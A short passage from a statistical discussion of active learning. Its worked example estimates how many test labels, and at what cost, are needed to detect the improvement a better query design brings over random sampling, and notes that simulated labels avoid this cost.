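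New human labels would solve these problems, but measuring the improvement would take many test labels. Suppose a developer fits a model with 4,096 features to 100,000 labels, and a better design has an FIR 20% below that of random sampling. If the model is correct, the expected excess log-loss is 0.0205 with random queries and 0.0164 with the better design. On a single test label, the difference between the two models' log-losses has a standard deviation of about 0.27. To detect the average difference of 0.004 four times out of five at the 5% significance level, the developer would need about 34,000 test labels, which would cost about $45,000 at $1.30 each. With simulated labels, the experimenter knows the true probabilities and can calculate the excess log-loss exactly, without test labels.
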